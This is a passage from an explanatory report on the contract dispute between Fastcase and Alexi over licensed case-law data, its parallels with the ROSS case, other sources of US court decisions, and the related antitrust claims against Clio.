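Section 1.7 of the licence lets Alexi use the data for "internal research purposes" but forbids any use "for commercial purposes" or for a purpose "competitive with Fastcase". Under Section 2.2, Alexi may not sell, license, publish, copy or distribute any of the data without Fastcase's written consent. According to the contract's introductory statements, known as recitals, Fastcase was supplying the data for Alexi's legal memos.

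Neither side now reads Section 1.7 literally. Both accept that Alexi could use the data to research memos that it sold to lawyers, although that is a commercial purpose in the ordinary sense. They disagree about what else Alexi could sell.

### Whether Alexi's research stayed internal

In 2022, customers sent Alexi legal questions and typically received a memo several hours later. Alexi's software found relevant passages in the decisions, and a person reviewed each memo before it went out. In October 2023, Alexi launched Instant Memos, which its software wrote by itself, generally within 200 seconds. It added a chat product in February 2024. In January 2025, it launched Advanced Legal Reasoning, a subscription platform on which lawyers type questions, read answers that cite decisions, and ask follow-up questions.

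Fastcase's *Counter-Defendants' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the licence doesn't cover the platform. Fastcase interprets "internal research" as research by Alexi's own team, and says customers now direct the research themselves and get charts, letters and contract clauses as well as memos. It says Alexi is free to build such a product and compete, as long as it doesn't use Fastcase's data.

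Alexi says only the interface has changed. Customers still cannot search Fastcase's collection. They ask a question, Alexi's software searches the decisions on Alexi's own systems, and they receive a written analysis. The licence does not require a human to do the research, and Fastcase delivered the decisions as raw files meant for software. Alexi argues that if Fastcase had meant the data for a few staff lawyers, each could have used an ordinary Fastcase subscription for $95 a month, and Alexi's yearly fee would have paid for about 210 of these.

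Fastcase has since stated its position more carefully. In its complaint, it defined internal research as work by Alexi's staff lawyers. Seven months later, in its *Counter-Defendants' Opposition to Alexi Technologies Inc.'s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), Fastcase said it had never argued that Alexi could not use software or AI. It objected only to a platform that customers operate. This position is easier to defend because Alexi's chief executive, Mark Doble, had been open about his plans. In October 2021, two months before the companies signed, he told Walters that Alexi was "fully automating the production of legal research memoranda", according to Alexi's *Opposition to Counter-Defendants' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026).

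Both sides' readings of the ban on commercial use have problems. Alexi says the ban only stops it from selling or sublicensing the data itself, and cites a Fastcase description of the restrictions that mentions "bulk sale". But Section 2.2 already forbids selling and licensing the data, so on Alexi's reading the ban adds little. Fastcase reads the ban as covering everything except memos, but that exception comes from the recitals and does not appear in Section 1.7. Fastcase also drafted the whole contract, and judges sometimes resolve unclear wording against the party that wrote it.

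Fastcase also says it gave Alexi a heavily discounted start-up price because the permitted use was so narrow. Alexi replies that another customer paid the same for a much broader licence that allowed it to offer a competing research service. If that is right, the price is weak evidence of what Alexi was allowed to do.

On competition, Alexi points out that Fastcase runs a database that lawyers search themselves and has never offered AI-written answers. vLex and Clio do offer them, but the licence forbids competition only with Fastcase. Alexi adds that Fastcase has not identified any subscriber it lost to Alexi. Fastcase answers that the licence bars a competitive purpose, whether or not Alexi succeeds, and that both companies sell legal research to lawyers. It also says Alexi stopped linking to Fastcase's site because it regarded vLex as a competitor.

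Alexi's fallback argument is that Fastcase knew about its AI products for years and accepted them. In September 2023 a vLex executive took out a trial subscription and received a 29-page memo. That autumn, Fastcase and vLex gave Doble an award for legal innovators, citing an AI tool trained on more than 30 million pairs of questions and answers.

Neither event shows that Fastcase accepted the later platform. The memo took a few hours to arrive, which fits Fastcase's account that a person reviewed it. Doble received the award more than a year before Advanced Legal Reasoning came out. Alexi's better argument is that it later announced its new products publicly, while Fastcase kept sending decisions and collecting the fee. Fastcase says the announcements did not reveal that the products used its data. But Fastcase was sending Alexi new US decisions every day and could have asked what Alexi did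 with them.

### AI training and the display of decisions

Alexi trained its search software on questions paired with passages from decisions that answer them, much as ROSS did. Fastcase does not object to the training itself. It says in a footnote that training would not have breached the licence if Alexi's team alone had used the resulting tool to do research and write memos. Thomson Reuters could sue ROSS over training because it owned the headnotes, whereas Fastcase can rely only on the limits in its contract.

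Proskauer noted in December 2025 that the case might show how a court applies such general limits to generative AI. Fastcase's footnote makes a ruling on training unlikely, but Leon may have to decide whether a chatbot's research for a customer counts as internal.

A lawyer who gets an AI answer needs to read the decisions it cites. Alexi says it first linked to free copies on Fastcase's website, but the links expired after 90 days, so customers could no longer check older memos. In 2022 Alexi began showing the full text on its own platform. Fastcase calls this copying, publishing and distributing its data, and says anyone with the link could open a decision. Fastcase is suing over a promise in a contract, so the fact that nobody can copyright a decision doesn't help Alexi.

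Alexi replies that the licence required it to store the data on its own servers, so the licence must have allowed some copying. It also says that Fastcase's Nina Steinbrecker Jack told Doble by phone that Fastcase had no problem with the display. Alexi wrote in its June opposition that Fastcase does not deny this, but Fastcase says Jack does. Even if Alexi is right about the call, Section 2.2 requires written consent, and Fastcase says Alexi has none. Without written consent, Alexi would have to show that Fastcase waived the requirement.

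Another clause requires any page that gives access to the data to state that it is for internal purposes only. Fastcase says Alexi's display of decisions carried no such statement. But the clause also suggests the companies expected some pages to show the data, though they may have meant pages for Alexi's staff.

Fastcase's strongest claim is probably the one about Alexi displaying decisions, because the contract's wording is so clear. But Fastcase's notice of breach did not mention the display, and Alexi says it could have fixed the problem by going back to links. Fastcase disputes that Alexi ever had working public links, and says it learned only during the lawsuit how much Alexi was copying.

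### The option to buy the backfile

Section 12.3 gives any company that acquires Alexi the option to buy Fastcase's entire backfile "with no restrictions". Alexi puts the collection at about 15 million cases. The parties have blacked out the price, but in its brief Alexi treats it as tiny compared with the $1 billion that Clio paid for vLex and Fastcase. A competitor of Clio could therefore buy Alexi and get the same US decisions without the limits that apply to Alexi. In October 2025 Alexi was discussing a sale with several companies at a valuation of more than $100 million.

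Alexi says Clio discovered the option while checking vLex's contracts before the purchase. Newton raised it with vLex's chief executive, Lluis Faus, on 27 June 2025, and the companies signed the purchase agreement three days later. Alexi says the agreement required vLex to try to get rid of the option and, if that failed, to end the licence.

On 20 October Walters phoned Doble and asked him to give up the option for nothing. According to Alexi, Walters conceded that Doble had a point in asking why Alexi should agree, but warned that "there would be trouble" if it didn't. vLex sent the notice of breach a week later.

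Fastcase denies inventing the breach to get rid of the option. It says Jack heard in spring 2025 that Alexi's salespeople were telling lawyers its product was "backed by the Fastcase database". She looked at Alexi's website and learned about the new platform. By May, Fastcase staff were describing Alexi as "very obviously in breach", weeks before Clio became concerned about the option. Fastcase accepts that the purchase agreement dealt with both the breach and the option.

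The May description makes it unlikely that Fastcase made up the complaint for Clio. But Fastcase waited another five months to send a notice, and Alexi says Walters mentioned no breach when he wrote to Doble in June and mid-October. Fastcase may have believed that Alexi was breaking the licence and decided to act because Clio wanted to get rid of the option.

Fastcase argues that its motive is irrelevant if Alexi did break the licence. It relies on *CorpCar v. Carey Licensing* (2024), in which the District of Columbia's highest court let a company end a licence because the licensee had violated employment discrimination law. The licensee said this was a pretext for taking its share of the market. The court held that a real breach was enough unless the company had sabotaged the licensee's performance.

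That is a strong precedent for Fastcase, since D.C. law governs the licence. But Fastcase still has to prove a material breach and a valid notice, and Alexi says it can prove neither. If Alexi is right, the motive matters again. Alexi also accuses Fastcase of acting in bad faith, and vLex and Clio of wrongly causing Fastcase to break the contract. Fastcase replies that its owners were entitled to protect their own economic interests.

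The option may have survived the end of the licence. Alexi says Fastcase now admits that it did. According to Alexi, Walters nevertheless told potential buyers in December 2025 that they would not get Fastcase's data. Fastcase describes his remarks as a truthful correction about what the option covered. Whatever Walters said, a buyer might hesitate to pay for an option that it would have to enforce against Clio.

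### The notice, the cut-off and the lawsuit

vLex sent the notice of breach on 27 October 2025, nine days before Clio's purchase closed. The notice accused Alexi of commercially offering a legal research product that competed with Fastcase. Alexi denied any breach on 3 November. Fastcase ended the licence and sued on 26 November, the thirtieth day after the notice, and stopped the daily updates on about 3 December.

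The licence requires 30 days' written notice of a material breach and a chance to fix it. Alexi says the notice was too vague to act on because it did not name the chat feature, the automated memos or the display of decisions. Alexi had always sold its research commercially, with Fastcase's knowledge, so it could fairly ask what had become unacceptable. It cites a 2018 California case in which the judge ruled for a licensee after the brand's new owner pressed the licensee for better terms and then declared a default without saying which products were at fault.

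Fastcase answers that Alexi knew which product Fastcase meant and refused to change anything. The notice asked for an update within five business days, but Fastcase waited the full 30 days before ending the licence. Alexi would have a better case if it had asked in November which features to remove. Because Alexi denied the breach outright, Fastcase can more easily argue that more detail would have made no difference.

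In December Alexi asked Leon to restore the feed while the case continued, and told him that Fastcase had sued to pressure it into changing the agreement (Alexi, 2025). LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that Leon denied a temporary restraining order and put off deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. The denial left Alexi without new court decisions but did not settle who had broken the contract.

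Alexi later withdrew its request for an injunction and instead asked for a fast decision on the contract claims. Leon agreed on 17 February 2026, over Fastcase's objection. The fast-track stage leaves damages, Alexi's antitrust counterclaim and Fastcase's trademark and trade secret claims for later.

Alexi says the lawsuit "torpedoed" its business and destroyed a planned merger. It cites a March 2026 exchange in which two Clio executives discussed Alexi's losses and consulted the AI model Claude. Most of Claude's output is redacted in the public version of the brief. Fastcase disputes that it caused the losses, and Leon will consider damages only if Alexi wins on the contract.

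On 3 June both sides asked Leon for summary judgment, and he scheduled a hearing for 8 July, with 20 minutes for each side. By 5 December the press had reported no ruling. Even if Alexi wins, it may get the feed back only briefly, because the licence's first term ends on 31 December. If the licence lets Fastcase decline to renew, Alexi's claim will be mostly about money and the backfile option.

### How Alexi's position compares with ROSS's

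| | Alexi | ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| Original supplier | Fastcase, 2021 | Casemaker, 2017 |
| Yearly fee | $240,000 for decisions and daily updates | $50,000 for updates, after $900,000 for the backfile |
| Alleged breach | Misusing the data | Not paying for updates |
| Feed stopped | December 2025 | January 2021 |
| Notice of breach | October 2025, before the feed stopped | September 2026, more than five years after it stopped |

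Fastcase emphasises in Washington that it gave Alexi notice and waited 30 days, while Clio says in Virginia that it owed ROSS no notice. These positions are compatible because Fastcase was ending a licence that both companies were still using, whereas Clio says ROSS had stopped performing years before. Fastcase also argues in the Alexi case that a material breach by itself allows the other side to stop performing, which is Clio's main argument against ROSS.

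A ruling by Leon that Fastcase could not stop the feed without a proper notice would still help ROSS, which could cite his reasoning if the notice terms are similar. The ruling would not bind the judge in Virginia, who has a different contract to interpret and may have to apply another state's law.

Alexi is better placed than ROSS to demand the feed. It paid its fees and used the updates until Fastcase cut them off, so nobody can say it abandoned the licence, whereas ROSS has to explain more than five years of silence. But Clio does not accuse ROSS of misusing the data, so ROSS doesn't have to defend how its product worked.

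Alexi and ROSS both rely on informal assurances from Fastcase executives, and in both cases Clio's side answers that the contract required something in writing. Alexi cites Jack's phone call with Doble, and ROSS cites Arruda's conversations with Walters. Jack appears to be the executive who emailed Arruda in February 2021 about pausing ROSS's invoices, so she and Walters could be important witnesses in both cases. ROSS at least has Jack's email, whereas Alexi and Fastcase disagree about what she said on the phone.

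The cases also share lawyers. Krannich and Wilson Sonsini represent Clio's side in both. Hafenbrack, who wrote to Clio for ROSS in October, was one of the lawyers named on Alexi's June brief, so he has probably seen internal Clio messages that the public has not. Courts normally bar lawyers from using confidential documents from one case in another, but he would know what to ask for in Virginia.

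Those messages might help ROSS argue that Clio wants to keep data from competitors. Alexi says that Clio doesn't intend to license Fastcase's case law to competing legal technology companies, although Fastcase did so for years. But even clear proof of that motive might not win ROSS the feed. If a Virginia judge followed the reasoning in *CorpCar*, Clio would only have to show that ROSS's failure to pay was a real and material breach. Missed payments are usually easier to prove than misuse, which in Alexi's case depends on the meaning of "internal research". ROSS's best answer, which Alexi doesn't have, is that Fastcase itself proposed to stop sending the bills.

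## How hard it is to get case law from anyone else

To reopen as a research service, ROSS needs the court decisions issued since its feed stopped in January 2021, plus a steady supply of new ones. A start-up looking for case law today has more sources to choose from than ROSS had in 2017.

### The free collections

The largest free source is CourtListener, a database that the Free Law Project began building in 2009. It holds over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts (Whiston, 2026, *Full CourtListener Data Access via API Now Included with Membership*). About 200 programs called scrapers watch court websites and download decisions as they appear (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*).

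Most of CourtListener's older decisions came from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project. Harvard's law library cut the bindings off about 40,000 volumes, scanned some 40 million pages and converted the images to text with software. For years, other companies could make little use of the text. Ravel Law, which paid for access and later became part of LexisNexis, had an exclusive commercial licence. According to the Caselaw Access Project's *What data do we have?*, ordinary users could read or download only 500 full cases a day from most states, so downloading 6 million would have taken about 33 years.

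Those limits expired in early 2024, and Harvard released the collection without restriction (Library Innovation Lab, *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project*, 2024). Much of what ROSS bought from Casemaker for $900,000 in 2017 is now free, but Harvard's version omits most lower court decisions, and nobody has proofread the scanned text.

Harvard's collection doesn't help with the decisions ROSS is missing. Its scans end with volumes published in 2018, and volumes donated by Fastcase extend it only through 2020. For newer decisions, ROSS would rely on what CourtListener's scrapers have collected.

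The Free Law Project believes that CourtListener has more than 99.9% of all published precedential decisions, according to its *Case Law* page. That figure dates from 2023 and covers more than three centuries, so the gap could be larger in recent years. One missing decision in a thousand, in a collection of nine million, would be about 9,000 decisions, and many of them could be recent. In a comment on LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?*, a law librarian's 2023 review, Michael Lissner of the Free Law Project wrote that the scrapers had been "imperfect and somewhat poorly maintained" while the project worked on older decisions, and that it was now fixing the scrapers. ROSS needs decisions from some of the years that were neglected.

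The same review found that CourtListener's opinion search had very few federal trial court decisions from the previous three or four years. A lawyer would notice that gap, because many legal questions never reach an appeals court. CourtListener's separate archive of federal court filings now covers every publicly available federal case, according to Whiston, but a developer would still have to pick the judges' opinions out of the motions and routine orders.

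#### Page numbers, corrections and overruled decisions

Lawyers usually cite a decision by the volume and page of a printed book. A court's website can't supply those numbers because the book comes out later. About 20 states avoid the problem by giving each decision a neutral citation, which doesn't depend on any publisher. For the rest, the Free Law Project is buying or borrowing the books published since Harvard stopped scanning them, and is scanning them itself. Palin wrote that the project had scanned more than 200,000 pages by April 2026 and hoped to reach 2.5 million by the fall.

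Copyright doesn't protect the page numbers, but someone still has to get them from the books, which also contain copyrighted headnotes. The Free Law Project wrote Blackletter, a program that removes the publisher's additions from scans. ROSS would need something similar if it scanned books itself, especially since Thomson Reuters has already sued it for copying headnotes.

Courts also correct decisions after posting them. A scraper that looks only for new files will keep the uncorrected version, so a supplier has to recheck old pages or compare its copy with the printed book.

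CourtListener doesn't mark decisions as overruled either, according to Vaquill's *Is CourtListener Reliable and Free?*. It does offer a file showing which decisions cite which others, and how heavily. A developer could start building a citator from that file, but it doesn't show whether a later court cited a decision to follow it, distinguish it or overrule it.

#### What ROSS could take, and on what terms

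The Free Law Project offers its data in several ways. The table draws on its *Legal APIs and Data* page, its *Bulk Legal Data* page and its *Membership-Based API Usage Restrictions*.

| Form of access | How current | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk files | New files on the last day of each quarter | Free, with no known copyright restrictions |
| API through membership | Fast | Not for products that bring in revenue |
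| API under a commercial agreement | Fast | Negotiated price and higher limits |
| Hosted copy of the whole database | Instant | Negotiated price, the most expensive option |

ROSS could use the bulk files to fill most of its gap without asking anyone's permission. But on 5 December 2026 the latest scheduled files were from 30 September, so a product that relied on them alone would be missing more than two months of decisions. Such a product might be good enough as a prototype, but lawyers would not pay for it.

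To sell a current service, ROSS would need a commercial agreement. According to its *How We Work With Startups* page, the Free Law Project bases its prices on a customer's means and how well the customer's aims fit its own, and prices start at zero. ROSS might get a low price under that policy because it has little money and the Free Law Project supported it in the copyright appeal.

The Free Law Project also gives away embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. A search engine can compare a question's embedding with those of millions of passages to find likely answers, even when they use different words from the question. ROSS had to use the Bulk Memos to train its own software to do this. The free embeddings would not give ROSS a finished product, but they would let it avoid some of the work that got it sued.

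### Collecting decisions from the courts

ROSS could also run its own scrapers. The Free Law Project publishes the code for Juriscraper, the program it uses to collect decisions, and for Eyecite, which finds citations in text. Keeping such a system running is the hard part, because courts redesign their websites without warning. This can break a scraper, and the missing decisions may go unnoticed until a lawyer misses a case.

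Federal trial court decisions are on PACER, the federal courts' online records system. PACER charges ten cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. Documents that a court has marked as opinions are free, but LLRX noted that district courts mark them inconsistently. ROSS would first have to work out which documents to buy, and every 100,000 unmarked decisions would cost up to $300,000. The Free Law Project estimates that a complete PACER archive would cost billions of dollars, though a case law service needs only a small part of it.

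Midpage, a legal research start-up, shows that a small company can do this work. It began with public data, including CourtListener's, and spent two years filling the gaps. By December 2024 it had more than 10 million decisions, according to LawSites' *Legal Research Startup Midpage Passes Threshold as It Achieves Full Case Coverage* (2025). It had raised only $2 million by then, which also had to pay for its search product. The collection still lacked criminal decisions from federal trial courts and all decisions from state trial courts.

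Midpage's example suggests that ROSS could build its own feed, but not quickly. If it took two years, ROSS would finish near the end of the licence term that it says runs until September 2029. It could shorten the work by starting with CourtListener's current data and adding only the courts that its first customers need, as it did when it began with bankruptcy law.

### Buying from another company

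In early 2026 Midpage began licensing its data to other legal technology companies. By July its collection had grown to more than 14 million published and unpublished opinions, according to LawSites' *Legal Research Startup Midpage Crosses Another Threshold of Coverage* (2026). Customers can search it through an API or connect directly to the database. Midpage promises new decisions within five hours of a court posting them and includes its own AI-based citator.

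CourtListener's free data is close to what ROSS wants from Clio, and it includes the older decisions. It has gaps in some bankruptcy courts, according to Midpage's *Complete & up-to-date*, and covers only some state trial courts. Otto Zastrow, Midpage's founder, told LawSites that free data was "just not good enough" for commercial litigation because it lacked statutes and had gaps in areas such as tax courts. Zastrow sells a paid alternative, but he knows CourtListener's data well because he has built on it.

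Midpage doesn't advertise a price for its data service, so it is hard to say whether the service would cost ROSS more than Clio's feed. Clio's feed would cost ROSS about $154,000 a year over the term to 2029 if ROSS had to pay the estimated arrears on top of the seemingly low 2017 price. ROSS would expect that amount to cover the missing decisions too. A new supplier may cost ROSS less than enforcing its old contract, especially after adding lawyers' fees.

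Midpage also sells research to lawyers, so ROSS would again depend on a competitor. Midpage's service also gives Clio an argument in Virginia against an order to deliver the feed, because it is harder for ROSS to claim now than in 2021 that it can't buy one elsewhere.

LexisNexis has a larger collection but is a less certain supplier, because ROSS would use the data to take research customers away from it. In 2022 LexisNexis opened a portal through which law firms and companies' legal departments could get data in bulk, according to National Magazine's *Separate markets in legal information*, but those customers use the data for their own work.

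#### What newer companies have built

Several companies have started or expanded research services without buying Clio's data, or without saying where theirs came from. Descrybe launched in 2023 with AI-written summaries of about 1.6 million opinions, which anyone could search for free. According to a review in LLRX, Descrybe and Midpage named CourtListener as a partner. Most of the other new companies in the review did not disclose their sources, but the reviewer suspected that many also used CourtListener. Descrybe has since added paid tools and a citator, and now describes its platform as serving both people and AI systems (Descrybe, 2026).

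Like Clio, Filevine started out selling software for running a law practice, then moved into legal research. Its chief executive, Ryan Anderson, told Ambrogi that Filevine already had the facts of its customers' cases but lacked a collection of decisions and a way to check that they were still good law. By September 2026 it had both, and its collection covers millions of federal and state opinions. Whoever supplied them, Filevine was able to get them despite having no history in legal research.

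Citators take more work than collections. Legora, a Swedish legal AI company, is hiring a team of attorney-editors as it prepares one, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*. But the established citators make mistakes. Ambrogi describes a 2018 study in which Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, examined 357 citations that at least one of three leading citators had labelled as negative treatment of the earlier decision. All three agreed on only 53. Hellyer judged that Shepard's had failed on 33% of the sample, KeyCite on 38% and Bloomberg's BCite on 72%.

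Those rates would be lower across all citations, since Hellyer's sample left out the many that none of the three citators had flagged. Still, a lawyer who uses Shepard's or KeyCite can miss an overruling. ROSS might be able to build a useful citator, but persuading lawyers to trust it would be harder, because they have relied on the older ones for decades.

### The argument that the data is scarce

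Elsewhere, though, Clio has described its data as hard to replace. Its finance chief said, "There's really three datasets like this on the planet," naming those of Clio, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, and added that many competitors would find it increasingly difficult to compete. LawSites reported that Alexi quoted the remark in its counterclaim. The remark fits Newton's view in 2025 that data is the only lasting "moat", or advantage that keeps competitors out. Ambrogi also raised the idea in his report on the ROSS suit, under the heading "Data Moat", and referred readers to an interview with Newton that he had posted that week.

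The Free Law Project advises start-ups that "public domain data is not a reliable moat" and that a company with nothing but access to data is "in trouble". It has an interest in that view, since its mission is to make the data available to everyone.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Clio's finance chief was describing a collection that includes vLex's international library, which nobody could assemble from court websites in two years. ROSS is asking only for the recent US decisions in that collection, which are much easier to replace. Clio's remarks are therefore good evidence that it values its data as a barrier to competitors, but they do little to show that ROSS can't get case law elsewhere.

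#### Alexi's antitrust counterclaim

Alexi has based an antitrust claim on Clio's remarks. In January 2026, alongside its contract claims, it alleged that Clio's purchase of vLex and Fastcase violated Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

Alexi defines two markets. Companies in the first supply comprehensive databases of primary law (decisions, statutes and regulations), and companies in the second sell AI legal analysis to lawyers. Alexi says that only Westlaw, LexisNexis and Fastcase are in the first market, and that only Fastcase licensed its database to independent AI companies for use in their software. Westlaw refused, and LexisNexis made what Alexi calls an exclusive arrangement with Harvey, a legal AI company.

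On this theory, the harm spreads from the first market to the second. Before the purchase, Fastcase earned money by supplying AI companies. Clio sells its own AI research, so it can gain more by withholding the data and winning those companies' customers than it loses in licence fees. Rivals without the data then offer worse products or close, and lawyers pay more. Alexi says the option to buy Fastcase's backfile would let its buyer create a fourth comprehensive database (Mach, 2026, *Alexi claims Fastcase lawsuit is ‘sham litigation’ engineered by Clio*). A Clio spokesperson called Alexi's allegations "baseless" and said the dispute was about compliance with a licence.

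When Fastcase opposed Alexi's emergency request for the feed in December 2025, one of its witnesses said that LexisNexis and other major providers actively license primary law to AI companies such as Harvey. Fastcase argued that Alexi could get data elsewhere but didn't want to pay more than the "bargain-basement price" in its 2021 licence, according to LawSites.

The Harvey deal supports Fastcase less than it first appears to. If the deal is exclusive, as Alexi says, LexisNexis has chosen one AI company and shut out the others. If it isn't, Alexi still might not get similar terms, because Harvey is far larger and richer.

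Midpage is a better answer. It started licensing its data at about the time Alexi filed the counterclaim, so Alexi's description of the first market may have been accurate for most of its four years with Fastcase and out of date soon after. Alexi can reply that Midpage is not yet comprehensive, because it is new, has some gaps, and added full coverage of statutes and regulations only in July 2026. A judge would ask whether customers would switch to Midpage or CourtListener if Clio raised its price.

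The argument about price isn't a complete defence either, because a merger can harm competition by making rivals pay more for something they need, even if they can still get it. But antitrust law doesn't entitle a company to cheap supplies, so Alexi would have to show that the merger caused a price increase large enough to weaken competition.

Judge Leon has not ruled on any of this. When he refused to restore the feed in December 2025, he wrote that Alexi's claimed harm was "primarily economic" and too speculative for emergency relief. A month later, Alexi said it had laid off two-thirds of its staff. The layoffs are concrete harm, but Alexi blamed them partly on the lawsuit for scaring off buyers and customers, so they don't show how much damage came from losing the data.

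### How courts have handled similar claims

ROSS once made an antitrust claim against Thomson Reuters, accusing it of tying, which means refusing to sell one product (here Westlaw's database) unless the customer also takes another (its search engine). ROSS wanted the court to make Thomson Reuters sell the two separately, according to National Magazine's *Digging in*. Thomson Reuters replied that there was no market for a legal database without a search engine, and that ROSS was looking for an excuse after being caught copying.

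In 2022, Judge Leonard Stark refused to dismiss the tying claim. He reasoned that Westlaw's owner used to sell court decisions in printed books, which supported ROSS's view that the decisions and the search tool were separate products. ROSS had also pointed to Fastcase, which sold legal data in bulk. But National Magazine reported that Stark dismissed ROSS's claim that the copyright suit was a "sham" meant only to hurt a competitor.

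Stark ruled at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true. No reported decision has found Thomson Reuters liable for tying, and the issue was not part of the Third Circuit appeal. Alexi can cite Stark's reasoning to support its claim that there is a separate database market, but Leon doesn't have to follow it. The outcome of ROSS's sham claim is less encouraging for Alexi, which makes the same accusation against Fastcase. A lawsuit generally counts as a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it, and Thomson Reuters went on to win most of its case against ROSS.

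A newer case challenges an acquisition, as Alexi does. On 1 October 2026, two days after ROSS lost its appeal, the Rubin Law Office of Carlsbad, California, filed a proposed class action against Thomson Reuters over its 2023 purchase of the research company Casetext for $650 million. In a class action, one party sues on behalf of many in the same position. The firm calls the deal a "killer acquisition", in which a company buys a rival to get rid of it, according to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026). It alleges that Westlaw had no generative AI of its own when Casetext launched its AI assistant, CoCounsel, and that Thomson Reuters bought its cheapest serious competitor and shut it down. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* also describes the closure of Casetext's platform as central to the complaint.

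The Casetext plaintiff has one advantage over Alexi and ROSS because it is a customer, a law firm complaining about the loss of a cheaper product. Antitrust law protects competition for the benefit of customers, and judges are wary of suits by competitors, who may only want less competition. But Thomson Reuters still sells CoCounsel, so it can argue that it kept Casetext's main innovation and offered it to more lawyers.

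### Whether ROSS has an antitrust case against Clio

Clio's suit against ROSS raises a contract question, so the Virginia judge can decide whether the 2017 licence still binds Clio without deciding how many companies sell case law or whether Clio should have been allowed to buy vLex. As of 5 December 2026, the press had reported no antitrust claim by ROSS against Clio.

ROSS could still add an antitrust counterclaim when it answers Clio's complaint. Its lawyer, Hafenbrack, worked in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and represented the government in its 2023 case against Google, according to LawSites. He has already developed an antitrust theory against Clio for Alexi's counterclaim.

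ROSS would find it harder than Alexi to prove that Clio's refusal to supply it was illegal. American companies can usually refuse to supply a competitor, even a small one. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) for a company that had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival in order to hurt it, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it described that case as close to the limit of what the law forbids. Fastcase stopped supplying ROSS when ROSS closed, more than four years before Clio bought the business, so Clio could argue that it had only declined to resume an arrangement that had already ended.

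ROSS would also have to prove that it needs Clio's data to compete. That would be awkward to argue while raising money for a relaunch, because investors will want to hear that ROSS can get case law from the Free Law Project or Midpage if it loses in Virginia.
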